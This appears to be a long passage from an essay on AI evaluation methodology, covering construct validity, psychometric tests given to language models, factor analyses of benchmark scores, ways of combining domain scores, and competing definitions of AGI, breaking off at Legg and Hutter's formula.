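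Some engineers would reply that a benchmark is just a quick way to compare versions of a model and needs no theory. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but they object when someone presents the score as a finding about intelligence or progress.

### Whether a capability needs a theory

Cronbach and Meehl proposed choosing between rival descriptions of a score by checking what else each one predicts. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and counts against ambition.

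Cronbach and Meehl called the system of expected relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. On their account, "anxiety" gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Some of the relations must involve something observable, or the theory could never be shown to be wrong. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

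Freiesleben wants AI researchers to draw up such a network before they write any questions. For reasoning, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, into broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. Researchers would then check that two benchmarks for the same task agree, and that reasoning scores rise with working memory scores but are only weakly related to emotional intelligence. He cites studies in which language models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Such a result could mean that the reasoning tests measure something else, or that categories of human ability don't fit language models well. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

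Borsboom and colleagues would require far more evidence, because they hold that the attribute must exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this for a language model. Reynolds argues instead that many decisions need no theory of capability. For example, a law firm can test whether a particular product, with a lawyer checking its work, produces sound memos on the firm's own cases, and the result is useful whether or not the model "reasons".

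Cronbach and Meehl would have agreed with Reynolds about the law firm. They wrote that an employer needn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks, so long as a block test predicts something the employer does care about. But a counsellor, they added, often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has studied, and needs a general concept such as anxiety to do so. People who call a system AGI are in the counsellor's position, because they make claims about tasks on which nobody has tested it. They therefore need a theory of how abilities are related. The theory can be rough, since Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a new concept may start out as little more than a summary of results that tend to occur together.

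### Giving human tests to machines

The easiest way to get a ready-made network is to borrow tests that psychologists have already validated on people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) tried this by giving 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. These questionnaires are about attitudes, so they bear more on propensity than on capability, but the inference from a score to behaviour elsewhere is the same.

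The researchers paired each questionnaire with an everyday task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. The models also recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users whose requests were otherwise the same, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. One model couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks, so the comparison covered the other 16.

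Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for instance, tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not rank the models by their behaviour, since their correlations with the everyday tasks were weakly positive at best and, for sexism and racism, negative. Models with lower racism scores tended to show a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they suggested to white and to Black users. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions about prejudice trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not. Many models also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. One small Qwen model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

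The evidence is stronger for racism than for sexism. In the letters, all 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, and some varied by more than 0.1 from run to run, so their ranking is partly noise. The housing scores ranged from 0.01 to 3.21, and their variation between runs was much smaller by comparison. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that researchers often haven't validated the behavioural tasks either. Counting stereotyped words, for example, may be an imperfect measure of sexism. Still, the housing gap matters whatever one calls it, and the questionnaire would have misled anyone who used it to choose a model. Agreement among tests did not guarantee agreement with behaviour, so a network needs links to what a system does outside tests.

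A common reply to these demands is that we infer human abilities from behaviour too. An employer hires a lawyer on the strength of exams and past work, without inspecting the lawyer's brain. This is a good argument against the claim that behaviour could never be enough. If varied performance justifies crediting a person with legal reasoning, anyone who says it could never justify the same conclusion about a machine needs a further argument.

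The reply doesn't establish that the same exam result supports the same conclusion about a person and a machine. A bar exam can be short because examiners already know a lot about the people who sit it. The candidates haven't memorised a large share of all published exam questions, and someone who can analyse a contract in an exam can usually also notice that a page is missing. Freiesleben warns that the training data of language models may have included the items of standard psychological tests, in which case the tests would measure memory instead of skill. Tests for people aren't always well validated either. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the validity of many popular measures is unknown, which is a reason to test those measures properly on people before relying on them for machines.

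### Two explanations of a high score in law

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 multiple-choice legal questions correctly. Each question contains a passage from a statute and a short description of a dispute. One explanation is that the model works out how the statute applies to the facts. Another is that it has learned from thousands of published questions which answers usually go with which words, such as "late notice" with "the claim fails".

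To separate them, lawyers could write 200 short statutes for an imaginary country, with rules that differ from real ones. One statute might allow a tenant to give notice up to 45 days late. For each statute, the lawyers would write two disputes that differ only in one fact, which reverses the correct answer. Under the tenant statute, the notice could arrive 44 days late in one dispute and 46 days late in the other. The model would see each dispute separately and get credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly.

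If the pattern explanation is right, the model will tend to give the same answer to both disputes, since their wording is almost the same. It could then get half of the individual answers right but almost no complete pairs. A model that guessed at random between two outcomes would get both answers right in about 25% of the pairs. If the reasoning explanation is right and the model keeps its 90% accuracy, it will get both right in 80% to 90% of the pairs. The experimenters should record these predictions before they run the test.

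The experimenters should check a low score before blaming the model's reasoning. They should ask it separately what each statute's deadline is, because it may have misread the text. They should also have practising lawyers answer the same questions, in case the statutes are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Running the test again without answer options would show how much the model depends on them. If it got 85% of pairs right with options and 40% without, the experimenters could say that it applies an unfamiliar rule well when given a list of possible answers, but much less reliably without one.

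Suppose instead that the model scored 85% both ways. The pattern explanation would then be very hard to defend, and we could reasonably say that the model can apply a written rule to new facts. We still wouldn't know whether it can do legal research, because the experimenters gave it every statute. To test that, they could give it a searchable library that includes some repealed statutes and check whether it still applies them.

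## From separate capabilities to generality

Suppose a model passes the test with the invented statutes, then equally careful tests in medicine, accounting and forty other fields. Its developer can now claim more than forty capabilities. The model still might not be general, because generality also covers tasks that nobody prepared it for, and the developer's list can't include those.

Evidence of generality comes in three kinds. Breadth is good performance in many domains. Correlation among abilities means that systems that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, which may be because the abilities have something in common. Transfer is success at a kind of task that neither the system nor its developer had prepared for. A model trained on one domain after another could have great breadth with very little transfer.

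### Breadth and transfer

Using many tests doesn't guarantee breadth. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks that range from graduate-level science questions to simulated office work. Zhu left an available benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. A model could rank first on all twelve and still be poor at interpreting pictures.

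Transfer is harder to test because someone has to control how the system is prepared. In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed it for that quiz, and he proposed a tougher challenge. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) describes his proposal. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests. At the easier level, the programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the harder level, the program would have to use what it already had, and Detterman would credit it with intelligence only if it passed that level.

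Chollet cares about preparation for a similar reason. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), he thinks a developer can "buy" performance at a task with enough data or narrow optimisation, so the performance reveals little about how the system would handle something new. Of the tests discussed so far, his foundation's hidden games come closest to Detterman's harder level. Unless Astra had practised on similar games, its success on them is evidence of transfer from one puzzle to another, but all the games share one format. In a stronger test, outsiders would choose several unrelated domains after the developer had finished the model.

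### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Correlation among abilities has the longest history of the three. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Later research has confirmed this many times. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor, called *g*, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

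Factor analysis is the method for finding such a factor. Suppose that several hundred people take three tests, with these correlations:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.72
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.63
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.56

The simplest model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks, has one general factor:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

The loading shows how strongly a test depends on the factor, and the remainder is whatever is specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The square of the vocabulary loading is therefore 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56, or 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor explains 81% of the variation in vocabulary scores,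 64% in arithmetic and 49% in puzzles, or about 65% on average.

This example needs a fourth test to check whether a single factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. If a single factor were enough and the fourth test's loading were 0.6, its correlations with the other three would be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If it instead correlated strongly with arithmetic and hardly at all with vocabulary, the analyst would need a second factor. Researchers often decide how many factors to use with parallel analysis, which retains a factor only if it is stronger than those found in random data of the same size.

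A factor summarises correlations without explaining them. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small processes and the tests happened to share some of them. Both accounts predict positive correlations, so finding a general factor doesn't show which is right.

### General factors in language models

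Ilić and Gignac treated language models as test-takers. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near copies, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, specialised knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Beneath it, Ilić and Gignac found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. They had expected four, one for each group of tests, but that four-factor structure didn't fit the data.

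This general factor is stronger than the human one, partly because the tests were long and similar to one another. The median test had 300 questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so random error did little to weaken the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All the tests were verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. For that reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise.

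Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor had changed over time. He used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. His four benchmarks were MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge; GSM8K, the primary-school arithmetic test; MATH, a set of competition problems; and HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs.

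| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer thinks that until early 2024 companies all improved their AI the same way, with larger models and more data, so every ability rose together, and that their methods then diverged. He interprets this as AI spreading out into different kinds of ability instead of converging on a general one.

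The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks. In a very large sample, unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 25%, but in a small one chance can produce far higher figures. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which destroys any real relation between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often. So the figure is compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none. Leading models were also approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks, which left too little variation in their scores to show much about how abilities vary together.

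Krakauer's comparison with a fifth benchmark, graduate-level science questions, is somewhat better. With seven models in each group, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. But the reasoning models can't have caused that fall, because it came between the second and third periods in the table, before they arrived. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with scores on the original four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90%. He objects, fairly, that the older models dominate the pooled figure because they were bad at everything and the newer ones are good at everything. Even so, the share was still 81% after he removed the effect of release date.

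Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. The remaining correlations average −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The subtraction probably causes most of this negative correlation. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones on others. The average correlation would be about −0.25 even if no model traded one skill for another.

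Zhu's newer and more extensive data come from July 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning models, and cover 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. If the benchmarks were unrelated, that share would be about 8% in a large sample, so this result is more striking than 80% on four benchmarks. The general factor evidently persisted after reasoning models arrived.

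About half of the variation in Zhu's main factor followed release date, as one would expect if each new generation improves at nearly everything. Models still differ in other abilities, too. Zhu predicted a model's score on one of the benchmarks for office and agent work from its results on the other eleven. The plain average of those results explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, but this small improvement vanished when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis whose second component separated out models with strong coding but weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

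The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and concluded that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, a strong general factor may partly reflect a narrow choice of tests, and high scores on all ten benchmarks are weaker evidence of breadth than they appear.

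### Why the factor can't show that one system is general

A correlation describes differences within a group, so it can't be computed for a single system. If someone gave a hundred chess programs twelve chess tests, the strongest programs would do best on nearly all of them and a general factor would appear, although none could do anything except play chess. Conversely, a hundred identical copies of a perfectly general system would produce no factor, because their scores wouldn't vary.

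Correlations also ignore the level of performance. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on one test would leave all the correlations unchanged. In Ilić and Gignac's data, half of the models solved fewer than 9% of the GSM8K problems, yet GSM8K scores correlated at 0.80 with scores on a test of mathematical knowledge. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer as well. A model can rank first on the general factor and still share a serious weakness with every other model in the sample.

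In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure of generality that applies to a single agent. They arrange tasks by difficulty and define a fully general agent as one that solves every task up to a certain difficulty, whatever the subject. They measure capability as the area under the curve of an agent's success rate plotted against difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by a quantity called spread, which is zero when the curve drops straight from complete success to complete failure.

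Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves everything up to level 5 and nothing harder. Another solves half of the tasks at every level, perhaps because it has mastered half of the subjects and knows nothing about the rest. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has a spread of 0 and the second a spread of 5. A smaller spread means greater generality, so a weak system can be very general and a strong one very specialised. For example, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored well overall in a test on letter sequences, but they were less general than most of the people tested. They solved some hard sequences and failed easy ones of other types.

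How general a model looks depends on how one measures difficulty. Counting the mugs without steam in a picture is easy for people, so on a human scale a model that fails at it while solving hard mathematics has low generality. If difficulty means how often models fail, the mug question counts as hard and the same model looks more general. Comparisons with human generality need the human scale, but a developer who wants to predict where a model will fail may find a scale based on model failures more useful.

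### Turning a profile into one number

Reports often combine results from many domains into a single total, which assumes that points in different domains are comparable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask why 0.75 on one task should mean the same as 0.75 on another. There is usually no good reason it should, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are.

Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in vision, while model B scores 70 and 75. A has the higher average, 75 to 72.5. If the evaluators replace the vision test with another reasonable one, on which A scores 70 and B scores 95, B leads by 82.5 to 80, although neither model has changed. Scoring each domain against a human baseline helps, since 75 can then mean "better than 75% of adults". But the evaluators must still choose which people to use as the baseline, and in a domain where most people perform almost equally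 well, tiny differences in performance will become large differences in score.

Calculating a total also means deciding how far strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. An ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) allows full offsetting. The geometric mean (for ten domains, the tenth root of the product of the scores) penalises unevenness, and the harmonic mean (10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores) penalises it more. The minimum counts only the weakest domain.

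| Rule | Nine domains at 90, one at 0 | Nine domains at 90, one at 10 | Ten domains at 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 50 | 81 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 81 |

An arithmetic mean of 81 could describe a system that is fairly good at everything or one that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The stricter rules, the geometric mean and the minimum, distinguish the two but have other defects. If the second system improves from 0 to 10 in its weakest domain, its geometric mean rises by 72 points. Its minimum doesn't change when it improves in any of the other nine.

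In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied these rules to the ten-domain score from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had an arithmetic mean of 58% and a geometric mean of 16%. Its true geometric mean was 0, because it scored 0 for storing long-term memories. Fourati got 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%.

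Fourati prefers to average the results from a range of rules, from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He notes that this is close to the model's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, and takes the agreement as support. However, the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability are different quantities, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

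No rule for combining scores suits every purpose. If a job consists of separate tasks, and someone else can take the ones the system can't do, the arithmetic mean is a reasonable guide. If every task needs all ten abilities together, the weakest may decide the outcome, and the minimum is a better guide. A bookkeeping agent that calculates perfectly but misreads one invoice in three will produce bad accounts. As Reynolds points out, an average can hide differences that a later claim depends on, so evaluators should publish the score for each domain alongside any total.

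### Jagged people, tools and colleagues

Whether a capability profile looks jagged depends on the scale, and the usual scale is human performance. Current models look jagged on it because they can prove theorems but still miscount mugs. People would look just as jagged on a scale based on what is easy for computers, since they see and move very well but can barely multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. Jaggedness is therefore a mismatch between a system's strengths and ours, and it matters whenever the system has to do work that people designed for themselves.

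One objection is that human experts are jagged too. A brilliant surgeon may be unable to fill in a tax return, and nobody concludes that the surgeon lacks general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan note that people differ enormously in ability, so there is no single human level to match. The objection works well against a rule that sets the overall score to the lowest score in any domain, because a blind mathematician would score 0 under any such rule that included vision.

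The comparison with experts is a weaker defence of a system that fails at basic things, such as retaining a correction from one day to the next, than of one that knows little about Danish tax law. The surgeon's gaps are mostly in skills that take training, and the surgeon could probably learn to do tax returns in a few weeks. An AI system would have to demonstrate that kind of transfer separately. The surgeon can also count mugs and remember what a patient said yesterday. Fourati argues that people who do lack a basic ability such as memory usually have serious impairments.

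A different reply is that a system doesn't need every ability itself, because a tool or a colleague can supply the missing ones. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Fletcher and Khan suggest asking which combination of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence, rather than which model is smartest. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this approach, since better memory software removed nearly all of Astra's apparent weakness.

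If a model needs a calculator, a notebook and a web browser, the generality belongs to the model and tools together, so evaluators should test them together and give the people in the human baseline the same tools. The model must also detect when it needs help, choose the right tool and identify wrong answers. A model that misreads an invoice with high confidence won't flag it for checking. If the helper is a person, some of the performance is human. When an accountant has to check every invoice the model reads, the accountant is supplying the missing ability, and evaluators should report how many hours that takes.

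## Setting the threshold: what each definition of AGI requires

Even a complete and accurate profile of a system's abilities doesn't settle whether the system is AGI. Somebody has to decide how good it must be, at which tasks, and compared with whom. Small changes in wording can have large effects. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the researchers gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The two answers were 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Both forecasts now look dated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites these figures when comparing competing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes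 that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about what the word means.

People have used the term AGI in different senses from the beginning. In 1997 Mark Gubrud used it for AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could work in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and hadn't seen Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, AGI required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Gubrud's definition is mainly about what a system could be used for and Goertzel's is mainly about how it learns, and today's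 definitions still differ in similar ways.

### Broad task performance

In popular use, AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Under this definition, only the quality of the output matters, not how the system produces it. The threshold depends on whether "people" means the median adult, an educated adult, a specialist or all of humanity together. For example, a model may write better contracts than most adults but worse ones than most lawyers.

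To support a claim under this definition, an evaluator would fix a broad list of tasks before testing, state what share of them counts as "most", and name the group of people the system must match on that share. If nobody fixes the list, no result can refute the claim, because a supporter can dismiss any failure as one of the exceptions that "most" allows.

The definition's appeal is practical. If a system does expert work across a wide range of paid intellectual tasks, asking for further proof of generality can seem like a philosophical quibble. Aguilera Briones takes this defence seriously but objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the person claiming the system is AGI chooses the tasks.

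Some researchers have instead looked for one task so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses chess to show the risk of this approach. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They added that the machine might instead use a trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. They were right to add this, since the computers that eventually beat the best players relied largely on searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing but play chess.

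MIRI describes several harder tests. To win the top Loebner Prize, a program would have to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures. In the coffee test, a robot goes into an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee, including where the coffee is and what the machine's buttons do. In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Each test has a clear pass or fail, but a system could pass any of them by using a shortcut. MIRI points out that Google's driverless car might have looked like AGI to a researcher in the 1960s, who wouldn't have guessed that Google would first map almost every road in the country.

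### Economic substitution

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This compares AI with the people who do the work now, but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose that in a small economy 60 people do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do computer jobs for $100,000. An AI that outperformed all the computer workers and none of the manual ones would cover 40% of the jobs but 69% of the wages, so it would meet the definition only if "most" referred to wages rather than jobs.

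The plural "systems" also leaves open whether a collection of narrow programs could count as AGI. MIRI describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI", which bundles the best narrow programs for many tasks, and says it would lack general intelligence because it wouldn't necessarily be able to transfer what it learned in one domain to another. But a bundle that could do most paid work without supervision would arguably meet the charter's definition.

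Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a similar standard, the employment test. To pass, AI programs must at least have the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. MIRI favoured this test and suggested drawing up a standard list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

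A convincing case that a system meets the charter's definition would compare it with working professionals on whole jobs, in a representative sample of occupations, and measure how much supervision it needed. Exam results would be only a substitute for this evidence. Showing that people still do better at half or more of the work would refute the claim. Figures on how many jobs firms have automated aren't enough on their own, because firms may be slow to adopt a superior system or quick to adopt an inferior one that is cheap.

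Supporters of an economic definition can say it measures what most of the public cares about. Critics usually object that economic value isn't a cognitive ability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions too. They define AGI as matching the mind of one educated person, and distinguish it from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The charter's definition is somewhere between the two. No educated adult can do the work of a surgeon, a plumber and a tax lawyer, so a system could match an educated adult and still fall well short of the charter's definition.

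### Graded levels

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The same levels apply to narrow systems, so a chess engine can be superhuman. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging AGI, the lowest level of general AI. They thought that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

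The grid has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from a tool under a person's control to an independent agent. A system can therefore reach a high level of AGI on the grid without acting on its own, whereas the charter's definition requires autonomy.

Supporters of graded levels can describe progress without arguing about whether AGI has arrived, but they still have to say which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark for their grid should include but did not build one, so nobody can yet prove or disprove that a system is at, for example, the Expert level.

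In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Morris, proposed a framework for testing that divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

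Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. The evaluators would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. A score below the median in even one faculty would indicate a significant weakness. A score at the 99th percentile in all ten would show that the system can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

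The framework describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half differs from one faculty to the next. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median would match or beat only about one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. Anyone who uses this framework to declare AGI should therefore say whether the system has to match a typical score in each faculty or a typical person in all of them.

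Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with invented profiles and have not scored a real system. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. The framework is still easy to use for ruling systems out, since a reliable result showing that a system lags behind people in one faculty would refute a claim that it matches the generality of human intelligence.

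### Parity with an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones and use ten domains, each worth 10 points, and an AI must score all 100 points to count as AGI.

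| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain consists of smaller tests, which explain some surprising scores. GPT-5 was trained on an enormous amount of text but got only 4 of 10 points for retrieving memories, partly because 4 of those points depend on not inventing facts, and it earned none of them. For speed, it got credit for reading, writing and simple arithmetic but none for reaction time or moving a mouse pointer. The test of storing memories includes questions a colleague could easily answer, such as what the two of you discussed yesterday.

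These scores are now old. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, uses their 2025 figures. Later models would probably gain points, for example on adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback), where GPT-5 scored 0. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

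How much a current system would gain depends partly on whether searching stored text counts as memory. Many products can now search notes or transcripts of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a memory that learns continually from experience. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so a system that correctly recalls yesterday's discussion by searching a transcript would demonstrate memory under their framework. Under the educated-adult definition, a grader could give that system the points because it passed the test, or withhold them because it lacks the ability the test is supposed to measure. Up to 10 points could depend on that choice.

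The total also depends on giving speed as much weight as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. A system that scores 100 has full marks in every domain, so its total would be the same under any weighting, or under the averages and minimums that Fourati and others have proposed. The choice of rule therefore affects only how close a system below 100 appears to be to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

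The domains in this definition come from a theory that psychologists developed before the dispute about AGI, so a company can't drop the ones where its model is weak. A confirmed failure in any domain is enough to refute a claim that a system is AGI. Confirming success is harder, because the tests may not measure the same abilities in machines as in people, and graders can use different questions and reach different totals. The comparison with people is also imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. So GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical adult's ability.

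### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's complaint that developers can raise a system's performance with enough preparation applies to all the definitions so far. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how different the new tasks are. If two people with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence.

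The comparison is with an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar problem. Chollet's definition gives a scale without a threshold, but in December 2024 he suggested a practical one, which is that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single new family of such tasks would refute a claim that AGI has arrived, so confirming the claim would take a long, determined search that found none. In November 2026, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* still reported such tasks, although the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try.

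Aguilera Briones credits this approach with detecting an inability to cope with something new, which high scores on other tests can hide. The main objection is that a test built from abstract puzzles may measure only a talent for such puzzles. Chollet's supporters answer that the puzzles are varied and that ordinary people find them easy, so a system that fails them must lack something basic. This is a good reason to take failure seriously, but it is less helpful for interpreting success.

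A claim of AGI under Chollet's definition needs an account of the system's training as well as its test score. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depends only on its moves within a game, but the definition also counts experience from before the game, which for a language model includes all its training. A model that had practised on millions of similar games could score very well and still be an inefficient learner.

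### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition that doesn't mention people. They started from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ), summed over all environments μ

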